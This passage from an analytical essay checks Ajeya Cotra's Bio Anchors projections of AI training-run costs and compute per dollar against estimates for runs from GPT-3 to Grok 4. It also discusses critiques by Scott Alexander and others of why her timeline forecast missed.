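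The choice between Cotra's inputs and the tournament's matters much less for people who think that little computation is needed. If a transformative model takes 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it becomes affordable in about 2029 on Cotra's inputs and in about 2034 on the tournament's. Another commenter thought that even Kokotajlo's dates would be notably later if he adopted the tournament's numbers, because they allow almost no growth in spending. Five years is a notable delay for someone who expects transformative AI around 2030.

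## How did spending up to 2026 compare with the projection?

The most expensive known runs cost less than Cotra projected, but spending after 2020 grew faster than she expected, so the gap narrowed. GPT-3 cost about a quarter of her figure for the end of 2020. The most expensive 2025 run with a public cost estimate trained xAI's language model Grok 4. It cost about $490 million, roughly half the $1 billion she projected. But it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the 4 × 10²⁶ she expected $1 billion to buy.

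### The most expensive run of each year

Cotra's forecasts are for completed runs, published or not, so the table lists each run by the date its developer finished it, as far as is known. She gave figures for the end of 2020, the end of 2021 and 2025. The projections marked "about" are for other dates and assume constant growth from $80 million to $1 billion, then her two-year doubling time.

| Run | Finished | Cotra's projection | Cost at rental prices | Amortised hardware cost |
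|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $20 million | $5.3 million | $1.8 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | $80 million | roughly $16 million | roughly $5 million |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | about $130 million | $78 million | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra | late 2023 | about $320 million | $191 million | $30 million |
| GPT-4.5 | around the end of 2024 | about $700 million | $390 million | no estimate |
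| Grok 4 | mid-2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | no estimate |
| Later runs | 2026 | about $1.4 billion | no estimate | no estimate |

The table uses a long-term rental rate for GPT-3, but even at Amazon's highest price the run would have cost $13.3 million, well below $20 million. The estimate for Gopher, which DeepMind may have finished that December, is only about $7.2 million.

The evidence for 2021 is the weakest. Epoch AI's 2023 study put Megatron-Turing NLG at $2.1 million, three times its figure for GPT-3, and the table multiplies GPT-3's better-documented costs by that ratio. Using Amazon's highest price gives about $40 million, half of Cotra's target. Some company may have finished a more expensive run that year without describing it, but the disclosures covered here contain no evidence of one.

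OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024), which used Epoch AI's data, put the cost of the final training run at $78 million at cloud prices, almost twice the amortised estimate by Cottier and colleagues. By the cloud-price estimate, spending reached Cotra's $80 million about eight months late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, but he did not say what the sum covered. His figure fits the $140–190 million implied for the whole project better than it fits either estimate for the final run.

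GPT-4 also gives some support to Cotra's belief that the largest training runs were unpublished. In January 2023, Epoch AI still listed Google's Minerva as the most expensive run, at $3.27 million, although OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 five months earlier at 12 times that cost. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's method, since the same study put GPT-3 at $0.7 million and a later estimate put it at $1.8 million. Correcting Minerva by the same factor leaves GPT-4 about five times as expensive, which is within Cotra's range of 2 to 8. A gap between published and unpublished runs existed by late 2022, though the evidence for one in mid-2020 was poor.

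The estimated cost of a training run can depend heavily on the price basis. The AI Index put Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, at $191 million, more than six times the $30 million estimated by Cottier and colleagues, who put a low value on Google's own TPUs. Gemini Ultra cost less than GPT-4 by Cottier and colleagues' estimates and about two and a half times as much by the AI Index's.

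The $390 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a rental cost based on Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is also best read as a rental cost. It works out at about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is about $1.75 an hour for an H100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of the time, running at half its peak speed. A large customer might have paid close to that to rent one. But xAI owned its cluster, and cloud prices average about twice the amortised cost, so the Grok 4 run may have used up only about $250 million of hardware.

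From GPT-4 onwards, the rental costs were between 49% and 61% of Cotra's projection. Before that they were a smaller share, about a quarter in 2020 and a fifth in 2021. None of the estimates covered here is for a run finished in 2026.

### What forecasters expected in 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, the month OpenAI finished GPT-4, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* lowered the odds of a billion-dollar training run by 2025. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, she was right to lower them, though the downturn in technology shares that prompted the change didn't last.

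In the same update, Cotra also gave a reason to expect higher spending. She had projected investment as a simple trend, and now thought she should have made it depend on results, because companies would probably invest more than the historical trend implied if AI systems turned out to have lucrative uses. She was also somewhat surprised that companies had not commercialised language models more vigorously. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and the investment boom that followed fits her argument about revenue much better than her worry about share prices.

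GPT-4's training cost exceeded the tournament's median forecast for the end of 2024, $35 million, before the tournament closed in October 2022, though the forecasters could not have known this. On the amortised estimate, it exceeded the median only narrowly. At cloud prices, it also exceeded $70 million, the forecasters' most aggressive figure. GPT-4.5 later cost about 11 times their median.

The question covered both released and unreleased models. Hadshar found no sign in the forecasters' reasoning that they had allowed for unreleased models, and could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misread the question. Multiplying their median by Cotra's factor of 2 to 8 gives $70–280 million. Even $280 million would have been too low for the end of 2024, but by less than a factor of two.

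Kokotajlo was harsher, pointing out that even the most aggressive forecasts implied a largest run of only about $140 million in 2032. About half of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was in computing, so the forecast was roughly a quarter of what Microsoft had already committed before GPT-3 existed. Another reader replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, because they predated ChatGPT and Microsoft's larger investment in 2023. That is a fair excuse for missing the boom, but it doesn't explain why the forecasters expected so little growth from spending that companies had already announced.

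In 2023, Hadshar thought Cotra's $1 billion was a bit too high and the tournament's figure much too low. Later estimates support her on both, but her own guess of $650 million for 2025 was about a third too high.

The closest forecast with a published method came from Cottier, in the same Epoch AI study that missed GPT-4. He predicted $380 million for 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Extending his measured trend of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from Minerva's $3.27 million gives only about $100 million by mid-2025. He adjusted the result, partly by intuition, for biases in his estimates and for evidence that growth would slow. The study's separate trend for large-scale systems was much less accurate. It implied a cost of about $80 million at the start of 2030, but the largest runs had passed that level by 2023, measured at rental prices.

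### Lower spending, cheaper computation

In FLOP, the projection for 2025 was nearly right. Dividing Grok 4's computation by its cost gives the FLOP per dollar that xAI achieved:

Cotra's projection: $1 billion × 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 4: $490 million × 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Spending was half of what Cotra projected, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation as she expected, so the run was about 25% larger than her projection. The size of the run doesn't depend on how it is priced. If it cost xAI $250 million as the owner of the chips, each dollar bought 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the total is the same. Spending was then only a quarter of the projected $1 billion. The owner's cost is arguably the right comparison, because Cotra based the $1 billion partly on how much cash companies had.

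The earlier targets look less accurate when measured in FLOP. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $20 million in 2020 would have bought 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times what Gopher used. At her rate of about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the end of 2021, $80 million would have bought 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No training run is known to have come close to that in 2021, but GPT-4 exceeded it in August 2022, with roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

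Cotra's 2022 correction raised the largest affordable run for 2025 to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times what Grok 4 used. The original projection had set both the price of compute and the budget too high, and these errors offset each other. The correction made the price too low and left the budget too high, so both errors inflated the estimate.

In 2023 the corrected price looked too cautious. Epoch AI estimated that the best available GPU delivered 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and Hadshar concluded from the comparison that Cotra's 3.8 × 10¹⁸, though already out of date, would prove more accurate than the tournament's 7 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI's estimate was about four times what Grok 4 achieved at rental prices. The tournament's figure is closer than Cotra's to that rental result, but Cotra's is closer to the owner's figure of 2 × 10¹⁸. Neither comparison is exact, because the tournament question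 asked about a chip's retail price.

### Was it the baseline or the growth rate?

At rental prices, the cost of the largest run rose from $5.3 million for GPT-3 in mid-2020 to $490 million for Grok 4 in mid-2025, a 92-fold increase, or about 2.5 times a year. Cottier and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 2.4 to 2.5 times a year, over a longer period that ended before GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

Cotra's $1 billion projection was about twice Grok 4's cost. How much of that error comes from the baseline and how much from growth depends on which of her starting figures is used. Each row of the table starts from one of these figures and ends at $1 billion, so the baseline and growth errors in each row multiply to the same factor of about two.

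| Cotra's starting figure | Actual cost | Baseline error | Growth needed to reach $1 billion | Growth error, against the actual 92-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, largest published run, mid-2020 | $5.3 million | 5.3 times too low | 1,000-fold | 11 times too high |
| $4 million, middle of her range for all runs, mid-2020 | $5.3 million | 1.3 times too low | 250-fold | 2.7 times too high |
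| $20 million, largest run by the end of 2020 | $5.3 million | 3.8 times too high | 50-fold | 1.8 times too low |

With the AlphaStar baseline, two large errors offset each other. GPT-3 was a larger run than AlphaStar and used slower, more expensive chips than Cotra assumed, so the baseline is about five times too low. A six-month doubling time then overshot by a factor of 11.

The middle row is the fairest test because Cotra's projection covered unpublished runs, for which she gave a range. In that row, her baseline was close. Nearly all of the error comes from projecting growth of 3.0 times a year when the actual figure was 2.5, a difference that compounded over five years.

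Her $20 million forecast counts against the middle row, though, because she expected a jump within months. The jump came two years later, with GPT-4. From the end of 2020 to 2025, her projection then required costs to grow only 2.4 times a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured. With her end-of-2020 forecast as the baseline, she started too high and, if anything, expected too little growth.

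None of the three rows alone represents Cotra's reasoning, because she also supported the $1 billion figure with a guess about budgets. That guess was good, since OpenAI's research computing budget for 2024 could have paid for a billion-dollar run, but the company spread the money over many experiments and models. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), apparently from its author, compares Epoch AI's estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5 with about $7 billion for all of OpenAI's computing that year, including serving customers. By those figures, the final run took about 6% of the total.

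### Alexander's verdict

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report when it was new and again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He called her "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on FLOP per dollar, and wrote that her forecast failed because she underestimated progress in algorithms. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year, he wrote, while she had assumed an improvement of about 30%. Combining every input, she expected effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

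His evidence on growth rates comes from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which put Epoch AI's measurements into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Crox gives spending growth of about 2.5 times a year, improvements in hardware cost-effectiveness of 35% to 60% a year, and growth in computation of 4 to 5 times a year.

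"Pretty close" is a reasonable description of Cotra's spending projection for the years that the measurements cover. Her figures for those years imply that spending would multiply by between 2.4 and 4 each year, depending on the starting point, and the measured multiple was 2.5. Alexander's example of 1.4 times a year, equivalent to doubling every two years, was Cotra's rate for the years after 2025. It is far below the measured rate. Over five years, growth of 1.4 times a year multiplies spending by about 5, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by nearly 100.

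Alexander also separates willingness to spend, which he defines as money for chips and data centres, from the length of training runs, and says that Cotra ignored the length. But her forecast of what a run costs already includes its length, because running the same cluster for twice as long doubles the rental cost. Only the capital outlay stays the same. Alexander's figure for growth in real computation is 3.6 times a year, which is by coincidence the same as Cotra's total for effective compute. Dividing his figure by the yearly gain in cost-effectiveness gives growth of 2.3 to 2.7 times a year in the cost of a run, in line with the other measurements.

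Alexander makes a strong case that algorithms caused most of the forecast's error, but he overstates how much the measured trends alone would have corrected it. He says Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox reports that those numbers alone move the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from Crox's judgement that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to support with evidence.

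*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects giving credit for accurate inputs, arguing that a forecast should be judged by its answer. It also argues that recent progress came largely from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which Cotra did not model. A commenter replied that this gave roughly two years of progress nearly free but soon costs more than hiring people, so it does little to change the long-run dependence on training. The objection does not change what the training runs cost, but it means that the cost of the final run is a shrinking part of what companies pay for better AI.

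The slowdown Cotra expected after 2025 could still prove wrong. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will overtake her curve around the end of 2026, at about $1.6 billion, and reach 1% of US GDP in about 2032, ten years earlier than in the simple version of her projection. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Crox thinks computation can keep growing at its recent pace only until around 2030, because each leading company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. He expects nobody to do that unless AI systems already look very close to replacing human workers.
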